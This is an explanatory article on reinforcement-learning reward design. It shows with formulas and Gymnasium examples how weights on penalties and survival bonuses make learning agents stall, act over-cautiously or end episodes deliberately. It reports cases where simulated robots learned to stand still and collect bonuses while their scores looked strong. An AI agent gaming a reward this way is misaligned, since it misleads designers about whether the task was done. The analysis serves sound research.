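# How the weight on an auxiliary reward can make a learning agent stall or act too cautiously

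## What are task rewards, auxiliary rewards and weights?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. An engineer who wants a simulated four-legged robot to walk might reward it for keeping to a given speed and subtract a penalty for effort at the joints. If the penalty is large, the robot learns to stand still, as *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) reports, and if it is small, the robot moves unnaturally.

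The agent is the learner. At each time step, it observes its situation, called the state, picks an action and gets back a number, called the reward. For a walking robot, the state includes things like joint angles and body speed, and an action is a set of target positions for the joints. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. A policy can be random, giving a probability for each action. An episode is one run, from a starting state until something ends it. For ANYmal, the dog-sized robot in the 2019 work, a training episode lasted six seconds unless the robot's body hit the ground or the robot violated a joint limit.

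No single reward settles what the agent learns. What counts is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with a discount on later ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, three successive rewards of 1 add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Training ANYmal to walk used γ = 0.9988, which halves a reward's value for every 5.77 seconds of delay. The learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over the randomness in the policy and the environment. This policy is best according to the reward as written, but its behavior may not be what the designer wanted.

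Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* illustrates the idea with a gridworld, a board of cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time. Each move earns −1 until the agent reaches the goal. The return is therefore minus the number of moves, and the best policy takes the shortest route. This is a pure task reward because it measures only success at the task.

Few working systems use the task reward alone. Designers usually add auxiliary rewards, which are any further rewards or penalties on top of the task reward, for two reasons. First, success can be too rare to learn from. Booth, Knox and colleagues note in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that a reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else often matches the true goal exactly but is hard for an algorithm to use, so experts tend to replace it with something denser. Second, designers care how a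 robot does its job as well as whether it does it.

### Two ways of adding them up

The simpler way multiplies the auxiliary reward by a number, the weight w, and adds the result to the task reward:

reward = task reward + w × auxiliary reward

A penalty is an auxiliary reward with a negative value. When there are several auxiliary rewards, each has its own weight. *Reward Training Wheels* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines the rewards for two robot vehicles this way, with every weight between 0 and 1.

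The other way shares out a fixed total:

reward = (1 − w) × task reward + w × auxiliary reward

Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) use this form in *Decoupling Task and Behavior* to keep the overall size of the reward stable. Raising the weight scales the auxiliary reward up and the task reward down.

Either form can be converted into the other, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's return by that number and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If v is the weight in the second form, dividing the whole expression by 1 − v gives the task reward a weight of 1 and the auxiliary reward a weight of w = v/(1 − v). Going back, v = w/(1 + w). Weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in the second form therefore equal 1/3, 1 and 3 in the first. Each of these equal steps in v triples the auxiliary reward relative to the task reward, and so does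 the smaller step from 0.75 to 0.9.

So only the ratios between the weights affect which policy is best. The engineers who trained ANYmal used this when they fixed the penalty for a fall at 1 and tuned only the other penalties. Gymnasium's *Humanoid*, a standard simulated two-legged robot, has a reward that multiplies forward speed by 1.25 and subtracts 0.1 times the squared size of the action, as a penalty on effort. If forward speed is the task reward, dividing by 1.25 gives the effort penalty a weight of 0.08. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Humanoid* is a version of the same environment that returns speed and effort as two separate numbers and lets the user choose the weights.

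The size of rewards can affect a learning algorithm even when it does not affect the best policy. For instance, Booth and colleagues suspect that large rewards combined with a high learning rate make an algorithm less likely to settle within a fixed amount of training. The conversion fails if part of the task reward is outside the weighted sum. For their mobile robot, Freitag and colleagues keep the bonus of 10 for reaching the goal outside the sum, so dividing by 1 − v would also increase the bonus, to 40 when v is 0.75.

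### Kinds of auxiliary reward

Papers name the two parts differently and divide them differently. Freitag and colleagues' "base reward" and Wang and colleagues' "primary reward" are roughly the task reward. Work on exploration, such as *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), calls the environment's own reward "extrinsic". Freitag and colleagues include hints about progress in the base reward because they help the agent learn the task. Under the definition above, those hints are auxiliary rewards because they do not measure success. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* makes much the same distinction as that definition, separating rewards that define the task from "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn it.

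Such hints are called shaping rewards. In Wang and colleagues' navigation task, the robot receives a reward of 20 for reaching its target and a reward of 2 for progress, which gives it feedback before it has ever reached the target. The designer does not want a shaping reward to change what counts as success, and one type, potential-based shaping, is proven to leave the best policy unchanged.

A designer who penalizes the way an agent acts wants the best policy to change. Freitag and colleagues add three such penalties to the reward of a simulated robot that handles objects: one for effort (the size of the action), one for roughness (the change in action from one step to the next) and one for jerk (the change in joint velocity from one step to the next). *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021) shows that without an energy penalty, simulated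 robots tap their feet at high frequency, which wastes energy and can burn out the motors of a real machine.

Legged robots also fall over. A survival bonus rewards every step on which the robot stays up (5 per step for Gymnasium's humanoid), and a fall penalty subtracts a lump sum when it falls. *EFGCL* (2026), a method for teaching robots dynamic motions, uses a penalty of 100. A survival bonus adds a constant to each step's reward, which Knox points out doesn't change the best policy when all episodes have the same length. But a fall ends the episode early and the robot loses the remaining bonuses, so here the constant can change the best policy. Freitag and colleagues considered the same effect when they let their mobile robot's per-step rewards range from −1 to 1 instead of from −1 to 0. With only negative rewards, the robot could have stopped its losses by crashing at once. A robot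 earns the survival bonus whether it is standing or walking.

An impact penalty subtracts reward when the agent changes its environment more than inaction would have. A cleaning robot, for example, might lose points for knocking over a vase. Knox links negative side effects to attributes missing from the reward. An impact penalty is attractive because it might cover those attributes without anyone having to list them.

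Exploration bonuses reward the agent for trying things. Booth and colleagues cite one from Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning that grows the longer an action goes untried. It adds κ√τ to the reward, where τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried the action and κ serves as the weight.

A single term can serve more than one of these purposes, and its usefulness can change during training. Wang and colleagues observe that a collision penalty helps early on, when the robot has not yet learned to move carefully, but may later keep it needlessly far from obstacles. Auxiliary rewards can also discourage inaction, as with the auxiliary penalty of 0.5 that their off-road vehicle receives for stalling.

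Auxiliary tasks are different from auxiliary rewards. A tutorial by RBC Borealis describes them as extra tasks for the agent's neural network, mostly predictions, such as the depth of the scene in front of the agent, the next reward, or how close the episode is to ending. Training minimizes a loss that includes the error in each prediction, multiplied by its own weight. This is meant to help the network learn better internal features. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports an experiment in which an agent improved more when it had to predict depth than when it received a depth map as input.

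A badly chosen weight on a depth-prediction loss can make the network learn depth prediction at the expense of the main task, but it cannot make standing still earn a higher return, because the loss does not change the reward. Pixel control is a borderline case, in which the network also learns to change the image on its screen as much as possible. It does have a reward for this, but that reward trains a separate policy that shares part of the network, and it is not added to the main policy's reward.

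### Why the weight means little on its own

Suppose a robot loses 0.01 for every step on which it moves and earns 5 for reaching a goal 1,000 steps away. Each penalty is small, but over the whole trip they add up to 10, twice the bonus, so the robot gets more reward by staying still. Discounting shrinks the bonus much more than the penalties, because the penalties start at once and the bonus comes last. With γ = 0.99, the penalties add up to about 1, while the bonus is worth about 0.0002 at the start.

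The size of a penalty depends on both its weight and the quantity the weight multiplies, so a term with a much smaller weight can still produce a larger penalty. The reward in *EFGCL* has a weight of 5 × 10⁻⁴ on squared joint speed and 10⁻⁷ on squared joint acceleration, so the first weight is 5,000 times the second. But if twelve joints each turn at 10 radians per second and accelerate at 1,000 radians per second squared, the acceleration penalty is 1.2 per step, twice the speed penalty of 0.6.

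Gymnasium's humanoid shows both effects at once. Its weights are 1.25 for walking, 5 for staying up and 0.1 for effort, but these alone don't show how much each term contributes to the total reward. A humanoid that walked at one metre per second through a full episode of 1,000 steps would earn 1,250 for walking and 5,000 for staying up. The effort penalty could subtract at most 0.272 per step, since the robot has seventeen controls, each with a limit of 0.4.

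Designers can put the terms on a common scale, as Freitag and colleagues did by fitting each of their mobile robot's per-step terms into the range from −1 to 1. This makes the weights easier to compare but doesn't account for how often the agent receives each reward. At a weight of 0.5, the auxiliary terms can total as much as 0.75 per step. Before discounting, fourteen steps at that maximum give more reward than the bonus of 10 for reaching the goal, and an episode can last 300 steps.

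Booth and colleagues asked 30 experienced practitioners to write a reward for a simple gridworld, and 53 per cent wrote one whose best policy differed significantly from what they intended. This was partly because they judged how good each action was in each state separately, even though the algorithm would add up all the rewards.

### Stall and over-caution

If the weight is too low, the auxiliary reward has no noticeable effect. If the weight on a penalty is too high, it can cause a stall or over-caution. The idle policy is to do nothing, or as close to nothing as the setting allows. A stall occurs when training ends at or near the idle policy although the designer wanted the task done. Over-caution is a milder failure in which the agent does the task, but less often or less fully than the designer wanted, because doing more would incur a penalty. The robot that keeps needlessly far from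 obstacles is over-cautious if this slows it down or keeps it from getting through.

Both definitions have to mention what the designer wanted, because the same behaviour can be right in one situation and wrong in another. In one test of the ANYmal robot, the operators raised the commanded speed to 1.6 metres per second and lowered it to zero after ten metres. The robot was supposed to stand still at the end of that test, but standing still at the start would have been a stall.

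*Learning Energy-Efficient Air--Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) compares versions of a climbing robot under different energy penalties. It compares them at a fixed number of steps climbed, because a drop in total energy could also come from a robot that climbed less. The mean energy for climbing one step fell from 740 joules without a penalty to 505 joules at the highest weight, which is the effect the penalty was meant to produce.

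A reward can also produce too little caution. Knox imagines a car with a return of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that succeeds on nine trips in ten and crashes on the other has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked, although the people concerned would rather the car stayed where it was. If the crash penalty were above 90, staying parked would have the higher expected return. It would then be the right policy for this car, and would be over-cautious only if a better driving policy were achievable.

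## At what weight does doing nothing become the best policy?

Suppose for now that the agent is a perfect optimiser, which always finds the policy with the highest expected return, although actual learning algorithms can miss it. If this agent stands still, then standing still is the best policy under the reward as written, and more training will not make it move.

### The break-even weight

Run one fixed policy many times. On average, it collects a certain amount of task reward, T, and a certain amount of auxiliary reward, A, both discounted if the designer uses a discount factor. Neither amount depends on the weight, because the policy acts in the same way whatever the weight is. Its expected return is therefore

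return = T + w × A

which is a straight line in w. The line starts at T when the weight is zero, and its slope is A. For a penalty, A is negative, so it is easier to write A = −C, where C is the policy's cost, and the line slopes down. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, draw this picture with one line for each policy. At any given weight, the best policy is the one whose line is on top.

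The idle policy has a line of its own, with task return T₀ and cost C₀. An active policy's line crosses it where T − wC = T₀ − wC₀, which gives the break-even weight:

w* = (T − T₀) / (C − C₀)

The break-even weight w* is the task return gained by acting divided by the extra auxiliary penalty for acting. Idling becomes the better policy once the weight rises above w*. If idling earns no task return and no penalty, w* is T/C, the active policy's task return divided by its auxiliary penalty.

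If a robot earns 5 for reaching a goal 1,000 steps away and is penalized for every step on which it moves, its break-even weight without discounting is 5/1,000 = 0.005. With γ = 0.99, the discounted reward is about 0.00022 and the discounted number of steps is about 100, so the break-even weight falls to about 0.0000022, more than 2,000 times lower. A designer who changes the discount factor therefore also changes the break-even weight, and may not notice.

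When there are several active policies, each has its own break-even weight, and idling is best only if the weight is above all of them. As the weight rises, the last active policy to become worse than idling is the one with the most extra task return per unit of extra penalty, measured before weighting. This may not be the policy that does the task best. If some active policy does more of the task than idling at no extra penalty, no weight on that penalty can make idling best. For example, if a drone used as much power hovering as drifting slowly forward, an energy penalty alone could never make hovering the better choice.

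### A walking robot that can fall

A survival bonus can have the same effect as a penalty, because a robot that moves risks losing the bonus. Suppose a robot gets a bonus b on every step and another v on each step it moves. It never falls while standing still, but falls with probability p on each step it moves. The episode has no time limit and ends only when the robot falls.

The standing robot collects b forever, which is worth

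b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ)

The moving robot collects b + v on its first step. With probability 1 − p it is still up after that, and then it faces the same situation again, one step later. If M is the value of moving, M = (b + v) + γ(1 − p)M, so

M = (b + v)/(1 − γ(1 − p))

Standing is better when b/(1 − γ) is larger than M. Multiplying out and cancelling leaves

b > v(1 − γ)/(γp)

With v = 1, γ = 0.99 and p = 0.02, the right-hand side is about 0.505. For a robot that falls once every fifty steps on average, a survival bonus just over half the reward for moving therefore makes standing still the best policy. At b = 1, the value of standing still is 100 and the value of moving is about 67.

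The general formula gives the same number. The survival bonus is an auxiliary reward of 1 for each step the robot stays up, multiplied by a weight b. Before weighting, its discounted total is 100 if the robot stands still and about 33.6 if it moves. Moving also produces a task return of about 33.6, so the break-even weight is 33.6/(100 − 33.6), or 0.505.

The threshold depends on the discount factor and on how often the robot falls. It drops from 0.505 to about 0.06 with a discount factor of 0.9988, the value used to train ANYmal to walk, because a more far-sighted agent counts more of the future bonuses it would lose in a fall. The threshold rises as falls become rarer. At b = 1 and γ = 0.99, the robot should walk once it falls less often than about once in 99 steps. The formula treats the fall rate p as fixed, although it usually drops with practice.

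A fall penalty works more simply. Suppose there is no survival bonus, and the robot loses F when it falls. Standing earns 0. Each step of moving earns v and carries a probability p of losing F, so it is worth v − pF on average. Moving loses to standing once

F > v/p

which is 50 in this example. The discount factor drops out because the reward for a step and the penalty for falling on it arrive together. A penalty of 100, the size used in *EFGCL*, would make standing best for a robot that earned 1 per step and fell more than once in a hundred steps.

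With both terms in the reward, standing is better when

p × (F + γb/(1 − γ)) > v

A survival bonus of b per step acts like an extra fall penalty of γb/(1 − γ), the value of the future bonuses the robot loses by falling. With γ = 0.99, this penalty is 99b, so a bonus of 0.505 is equivalent to a fall penalty of about 50, and a bonus of 5 is equivalent to one of 495. A designer who would hesitate to set a fall penalty of 495 might still consider a bonus of 5 per step modest.

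### Ending the episode on purpose

The sign of the per-step reward can also push an agent in the opposite direction. Suppose every step costs c, and the agent can end the episode at any time by paying a penalty F. Carrying on forever costs

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

Suppose an agent receives a penalty c at every step and a penalty F for crashing, and has nothing to gain by continuing. If F is less than c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the best policy is to end the episode at once. With c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, any crash penalty below 10 makes a deliberate crash worthwhile. Without discounting, the threshold is c times the number of steps left. The mobile robot of Freitag and colleagues has episodes of up to 300 steps, so at a constant −1 per step, the crash penalty would have to exceed 300 to deter the robot from crashing at the start.

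If the same agent could earn 20 by reaching a goal in 50 steps, the trip would be worth about 8 after discounting and subtracting the step penalties, which is better than crashing. But if the goal is out of reach and the crash penalty is 5, the agent loses less by crashing (5) than by carrying on (10).

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tests for algorithms that learn from demonstrations, includes a pair of tasks that isolate this effect. In both, an agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode early. Every reward is +1 in the first task and −1 in the second. A perfect optimiser continues until the time limit in the first and ends the episode immediately in the second. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards ending episodes could do well on the second task simply because of that bias, so the tests include both.

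The effect also occurs with learned rewards. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains one network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from a demonstrator's and converts that network's output into the agent's reward. Depending on the conversion formula, the rewards can be all positive or all negative. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compares the formulas in several gridworlds. With positive rewards, the agent failed to learn the task in any environment, and its episodes always ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked well where finishing the task was the only way to end an episode. In environments with other ways to end it, such as GoToDoor, they led to shorter episodes but fewer successes than a formula without this bias toward one sign.

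The sign of the reward matters in the same way for much more general agents. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that idealised agents that plan across a very wide class of possible environments seek their own termination if their rewards are negative and avoid it if their rewards are positive.

### Why behaviour can jump

Raising the weight on a penalty never makes a perfect optimiser choose a policy with a higher cost, because the lines that are highest at larger weights are flatter. But the next policy it chooses can be very different from the last, so a robot may not become more careful as steadily as a designer might expect.

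Suppose a robot has only three policies. The idle policy has a task return of 0 and a cost of 0, the careful policy has a task return of 4 and a cost of 3, and the fast policy has a task return of 10 and a cost of 5. Their returns at different weights are:

| Weight | Idle | Careful | Fast | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 | fast |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | fast |
| 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 2.5 | fast |
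| 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | idle and fast tie |
| 2.5 | 0 | −3.5 | −2.5 | idle |
| 3 | 0 | −5 | −5 | idle |

Doing nothing becomes the best policy when the weight w rises above 2 (or 2/3 if the two weights must sum to 1). Below that, the fast policy is best. The careful policy is never best, because it beats the fast policy only when w is above 3 and beats idling only when w is below 4/3. A designer who found the robot too reckless at 1.9 and completely still at 2.1 would therefore not get the careful policy at any weight in between.

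The careful policy is never the best because it gives up too much task return for the cost it avoids. A robot that ran fast in 60 per cent of episodes and idled in the rest would have the same average cost, 3, but an average task return of 6 instead of 4. On a graph of task return against cost, the careful policy therefore lies below the straight line from idle to fast. If the careful policy had a task return of 7, it would lie above the line and would be the best policy for weights between 1.5 and about 2.33. Raising the weight would then move the robot from fast to careful to idle.

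This is an instance of a general result about weighted sums of objectives. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy matches on every objective and beats on at least one. Among the three policies above, careful is on the front because fast has a higher cost and idle does less of the task. The convex hull, as Roijers and colleagues define it, is the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of weights. If all the weights are positive, every policy on the hull is also on the Pareto front. But a policy can be on the front without being on the hull, in which case a weighted sum will never select it. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls this limitation well known, and *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) traces proofs about weighted sums back to work by Geoffrion in 1968.

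The front changes if the agent can choose its policy at random. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* notes that the set of attainable outcomes is convex, meaning that it has no dents, only when random policies are included. For discounted problems, *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as a reason for using weighted sums, since every point on the front is then optimal for some weight. But the careful policy is no longer on the front once the 60/40 mixture is available, and the designer still has no reliable way to get that mixture. At w = 2, idle, fast and every mixture of the two have the same return, so the agent has no reason to prefer one. At any other weight, either idle or fast is strictly better than the mixture.

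If the designer cares only about averages over many episodes, probably nothing is lost when the careful policy is never chosen, because the mixture does more of the task for the same energy. But designers often care about each episode. A robot whose battery holds 3 units of energy cannot run the fast policy at all, and people who depend on a delivery robot may prefer a slow delivery every day to a fast one on six days in ten. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine owner choosing between two sites that each have a different mineral and a third that has a smaller amount of both. The owner may prefer the third site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, even if no pair of prices makes it the most profitable. They add that flipping a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be inappropriate.

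Mixing sometimes doesn't require randomness. In another example from the same survey, adapted from White (1982), three actions give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two objectives. When γ is above 0.5, alternating between the first two actions gives a higher return on both objectives than always taking the third. A walking robot could similarly alternate between sprinting and resting, if the penalty and the task both allowed it.

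In some settings, behaviour changes gradually as the weight rises. Suppose a robot can walk at any speed u, earns u per step and pays a penalty of w × u². Its best speed is 1/(2w), so doubling the weight halves the speed. The robot becomes over-cautious but never stops completely. Now suppose that moving at all adds a fixed penalty, so that a moving robot's total penalty is w × (1 + u²). The best speed for a moving robot is still 1/(2w), but moving beats standing still only when w is below 0.5. As the weight rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the robot slows from 2 to 1 and then stops, so no weight gives a speed between 0 and 1. Fixed penalties like this are plausible wherever acting at all triggers a penalty, and researchers measured an abrupt switch in SafeLife, a game for studying side effects.

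### What standing still earns in Gymnasium

The example with b and v closely resembles the standard simulated walkers in Gymnasium. The humanoid earns its survival bonus of 5, which the documentation calls the healthy reward, on every step that its torso is between 1 and 2 metres off the ground, and the episode ends if the torso leaves this range. Hopper, a one-legged robot, has a survival bonus of 1 per step, a weight of 1 on forward speed and a weight of 0.001 on effort. Walker2d, a two-legged robot, has the same bonus and weights. Episodes for all three robots last up to 1,000 steps.

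The table compares a robot that stands for the whole episode with one that walks at one metre per second until it falls. The comparison leaves out the effort penalty and any discounting of future rewards.

| Robot | Survival bonus per step | Return for standing 1,000 steps | Steps of walking needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Walker2d | 1 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,000 | 800 |

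The humanoid earns 6.25 per step when it walks at this speed, so it has to stay up for 800 steps on average before walking earns more than standing. If its chance of falling is the same on every step, it can fall at most about once in 2,150 steps. The limit for Hopper and Walker2d is about one fall in 630 steps. With a discount of 0.99 and no time limit, the limits would loosen to about one fall in 400 steps for the humanoid and one in 99 for the other two.

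The effort penalty matters much less here. If the humanoid could walk at one metre per second without falling, it would gain 1.25 in reward per step and lose at most 0.272 to the penalty. The effort weight would have to rise from 0.1 to at least 0.46 before standing gave a higher reward. For people building their own robots in these environments, Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* recommends starting with an effort weight of 0 and increasing it as needed.

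Some versions of these tasks continue the episode after a fall. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) compares Gymnasium's Hopper with the one in the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of simulated robots. In the Control Suite version, a hopper that falls earns 0 but the episode continues, so in principle it loses reward only while it is down.

Several groups have reported learners that stand still and collect the bonus. In *Accelerate Reinforcement Learning with PID Controllers in the Pendulum Simulations* (2022), a hopper that earned about 1 point per step averaged 989 points, just below what standing for 1,000 steps would earn, and it seemed to have learned to do nothing until time ran out. A conventional feedback controller scored 581 on the same task, so the learner would look like the better hopper to anyone comparing only the scores.

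Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, found the same behaviour with a method that changes a policy's parameters at random and moves them in the directions that score better. The survival bonuses led it to policies that stood still for a thousand steps. They also criticise other researchers for counting the humanoid task as learned at a return of 2,500 or 5,280. Standing still earns almost 5,000, and falling forward at the very end can bring the return above 5,000, so they used a threshold of 6,000. They removed the survival bonus during training and put it back for the final evaluation. *ClipUp* (2020) reports the same problem with Walker2d and the humanoid, and uses the same fix. Both of the algorithms it compares then passed 6,000 on the humanoid.

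Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) tested the weight most directly in *Learning to Locomote*. They trained a two-legged walker in PyBullet, a different simulator, with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, and repeated each experiment ten times. For a fair comparison, they left the bonus out when they tested the trained policies. The default bonus of 1 gave by far the best walking. With no bonus, the walker fell forward, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced without taking a step. Their discount factor was 0.99, so by the formula above a bonus of 5 was equivalent to a fall penalty of 495. Standing would therefore have been the best policy for any walker that earned 1 per step and fell more than once in 495 steps.

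This agrees with the break-even calculation, but it doesn't prove that standing was the best policy available, because a skilled walker may fall less often than that. Reda and colleagues describe both failures as local optima. The evidence is clearer for the humanoid, where the best policies Mania and colleagues found earned more than 11,500 with the survival bonus included, over twice the return for standing still.

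## Why do learners stop moving when moving would pay more?

A perfect optimiser would have found the humanoid's running policies instead of ending up with one that stands still. Real learning algorithms can miss such policies because they improve a policy in small steps and evaluate each step by how well the current policy performs.

Policy-gradient methods, a common family of algorithms, for example, run the current policy for some episodes and estimate how much more or less return followed each action than the policy usually gets from that state. They then make the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely. The estimates assume that the agent will keep acting as it does now. If its current way of walking usually ends in a fall, a first step forward gets a poor estimate, even if a skilled walker could earn a lot from the same position.

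### How a robot runs out of practice

In the walking robot example, suppose the robot gets a survival bonus of 1 per step and another 1 for each step on which it moves, with γ = 0.99. Standing still is worth 100. Moving all the time is worth about 67 if the robot falls on 2 per cent of its moving steps, and about 167 if it falls on 0.2 per cent. Moving and standing still are worth the same at a fall rate of about 1 per cent.

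Suppose the untrained policy moves on a random half of its steps and falls on 2 per cent of those. This policy is worth about 75. If the robot moves on the next step instead of standing, it gains 1 immediately but adds a 2 per cent chance of losing all its later reward, an expected loss of about 1.5. The update therefore makes moving less likely. In general, it favours moving only when

v > γ × p × V

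where v is the reward for a moving step, p is the chance of falling on it, and V is the value of the current policy.

As the robot moves less, it falls less, so V rises from 75 towards 100. The expected loss from a moving step then rises from about 1.5 to about 2, which makes moving even less worthwhile. Once the robot stands all the time, it is at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, although walking well would earn much more reward.

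Practice could lower the robot's fall rate enough to make moving worthwhile, but the robot only practises walking when it moves. Suppose the fall rate halves with every 10,000 moving steps, and the robot needs about 10,000 of them before moving brings more reward than standing still. If the share of steps on which it moves starts at one half and halves every 5,000 training steps, the robot will take only about 3,600 moving steps in total, however long training lasts. If the share halves every 20,000 steps instead, the robot reaches the threshold after about 33,000 training steps, while it is still moving on 16 per cent of steps, and the updates then start to favour moving. In this example, the reward is the same in both cases, and the robot stalls in the first only because its policy changes too quickly.

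### A car that learns to stay in the valley

Continuous Mountain Car is a standard test problem with the same trap. A car starts at the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on the hill to its right. According to Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous*, the engine can add at most 0.0015 to the car's velocity per step, while gravity on the steepest part of the slope removes 0.0025. The car therefore has to rock back and forth to build speed. Each action is a push between −1 and 1, and subtracts 0.1 times its square from the reward. Reaching the flag adds 100, and an episode lasts at most 999 steps.

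Pushes drawn evenly from the whole range have an average square of 1/3, so they incur a total penalty of about 33 over a full episode, while doing nothing incurs no penalty. A car that reached the flag after 100 steps at full throttle would receive a total reward of 90. Even 999 steps at full throttle would incur a penalty of only 99.9, so before discounting, every episode that reaches the flag has a higher total reward than doing nothing.

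But until the car reaches the flag for the first time, the learner receives only penalties. *RLVP* (2026) reports that training language-model agents on a penalty alone reduced their success to zero in every run. On Mountain Car, many learners draw each push from a bell curve with a mean μ and a spread σ, and training adjusts both. Ignoring the limits on the push, the average penalty per step is

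0.1 × (μ² + σ²)

so the learner can reduce its penalty by moving both numbers towards zero. The loss of σ probably does more harm to exploration. When *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) held both numbers fixed on a reaching task, means close to zero gave the highest average reward. A small σ, however, means that the car rarely tries anything different from what it already does.

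According to the wiki page for an older release of the environment, Gym's *MountainCarContinuous v0*, an agent that does not reach the target soon enough will learn not to move and will never find it. In *GEP-PG*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) measured how often this kind of failure occurs with DDPG, an algorithm that trains one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to predict the return. DDPG reached the flag within 50,000 steps in only 22 per cent of 1,000 trials with random noise added to its actions, and in 42 per cent with noise added to the actor's parameters instead.

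A search that ignored the reward and tried varied policies reached the flag after about 3,800 steps on average. Its advantage over DDPG may come partly from keeping each policy fixed for a whole episode, which makes the pushes more consistent. Still, the flag is evidently not hard to find. Colas and colleagues attribute DDPG's failures to the reward, which drives its updates in the wrong direction until the first success.

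Other algorithms have the same problem. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) attributes the failures of many algorithms on this task to having both an action penalty and a rare reward. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) found that soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm widely used for robots, kept the car still to avoid the penalty.

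### What makes a stall more likely

Random actions help only if they take the agent somewhere new. Independent pushes to the left and right mostly cancel out, and *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) notes that this traps the car at the bottom of the valley. *Fade to... Red?* (2026) replaces SAC's usual noise with coloured noise, which has the same spread at each step but is correlated over time. If the correlation is positive, each push tends to go in the same direction as the last. Since the penalty depends only on the size of each push, this noise incurs no larger penalty on average than independent noise, but it can carry the car further up the hill. *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that correlated noise helped a great deal on Mountain Car, even with SAC.

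Colas and colleagues also got better results on Mountain Car when the noise started at twice the usual strength and faded to zero. On Half-Cheetah, a running robot that earns reward for any forward speed, the same schedule made no significant difference by the end of training.

An entropy bonus is an auxiliary reward for keeping the choice of actions random. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) describes how PPO, a learner without this bonus, got stuck behind a wall. Because PPO failed to get around the wall, its actions became less varied, which made it even less likely to find a way past it. SAC's entropy bonus helped it get past the wall, but such a bonus can also lead a learner to choose worse actions.

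But an agent can act at random and still stall. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained agents to find an invisible path across a gridworld within 128 steps. A step off the path sends the agent back, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. Without a penalty, agents with six different network designs succeeded in 6 to 20 per cent of test episodes. With a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path, the success rate fell to zero for all six designs.

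The penalties for 128 steps off the path add up to 1, the same as the reward for reaching the goal, so before discounting, an agent that reached the goal could not do worse than one that rested. But an agent that succeeds in 14 per cent of episodes earns an average of only 0.14 per episode, and 18 steps off the path cancel that. In the collapsed runs, the median episode had no steps off the path and lasted the full 128 steps. The agents' actions were still highly random, but they stayed in places where random actions brought no penalty.

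Adding a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations restored success in the five designs with memory. One of the two bonuses tested was only 0.3 times as large per step as the penalty, so it did not have to outweigh the penalty to get the agents moving. In a second gridworld, a penalty on each move caused no such collapse, which Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute to the lack of a comparable place to rest without penalty.

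Lowering the discount factor γ favours moving for the walking robot but idling for the car. The robot gains from moving when its fall rate is below about 11 per cent at γ = 0.9, but the limit drops to about 0.12 per cent at γ = 0.9988. A learner with the lower γ would therefore start to favour walking while it was still clumsy. For the car, a lower γ reduces the value of reaching the distant flag. At full throttle, the car has to reach the flag within about 240 steps to do better than idling at γ = 0.99, and within about 690 at γ = 0.999. If its first success takes longer, it does little to reinforce the pushes at the start of the episode, though it still raises the estimated value of pushes close to the flag.

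Finding the reward late may not help, even when there is no penalty. Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019), in *The problem with DDPG*, tested DDPG on a task in which any step to the left from the starting point earns the reward. When the learner found the reward within the first 50 steps, it always solved the task. When it had not found the reward after 1,600 steps, its success rate was 87 per cent. In the failed runs, the actor had drifted to always moving right at full speed. The critic correctly predicted that moving right slightly more slowly would also earn nothing, so training on its predictions did not change the actor's behaviour. Switching to data from the optimal policy after 20,000 steps did not fix the failed runs.

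Those agents were moving, but in the wrong direction. If actions were also penalised, the critic's predictions would no longer be flat around the actor's chosen action. They would be higher for smaller actions, so the actor would shrink its actions until the agent stopped.

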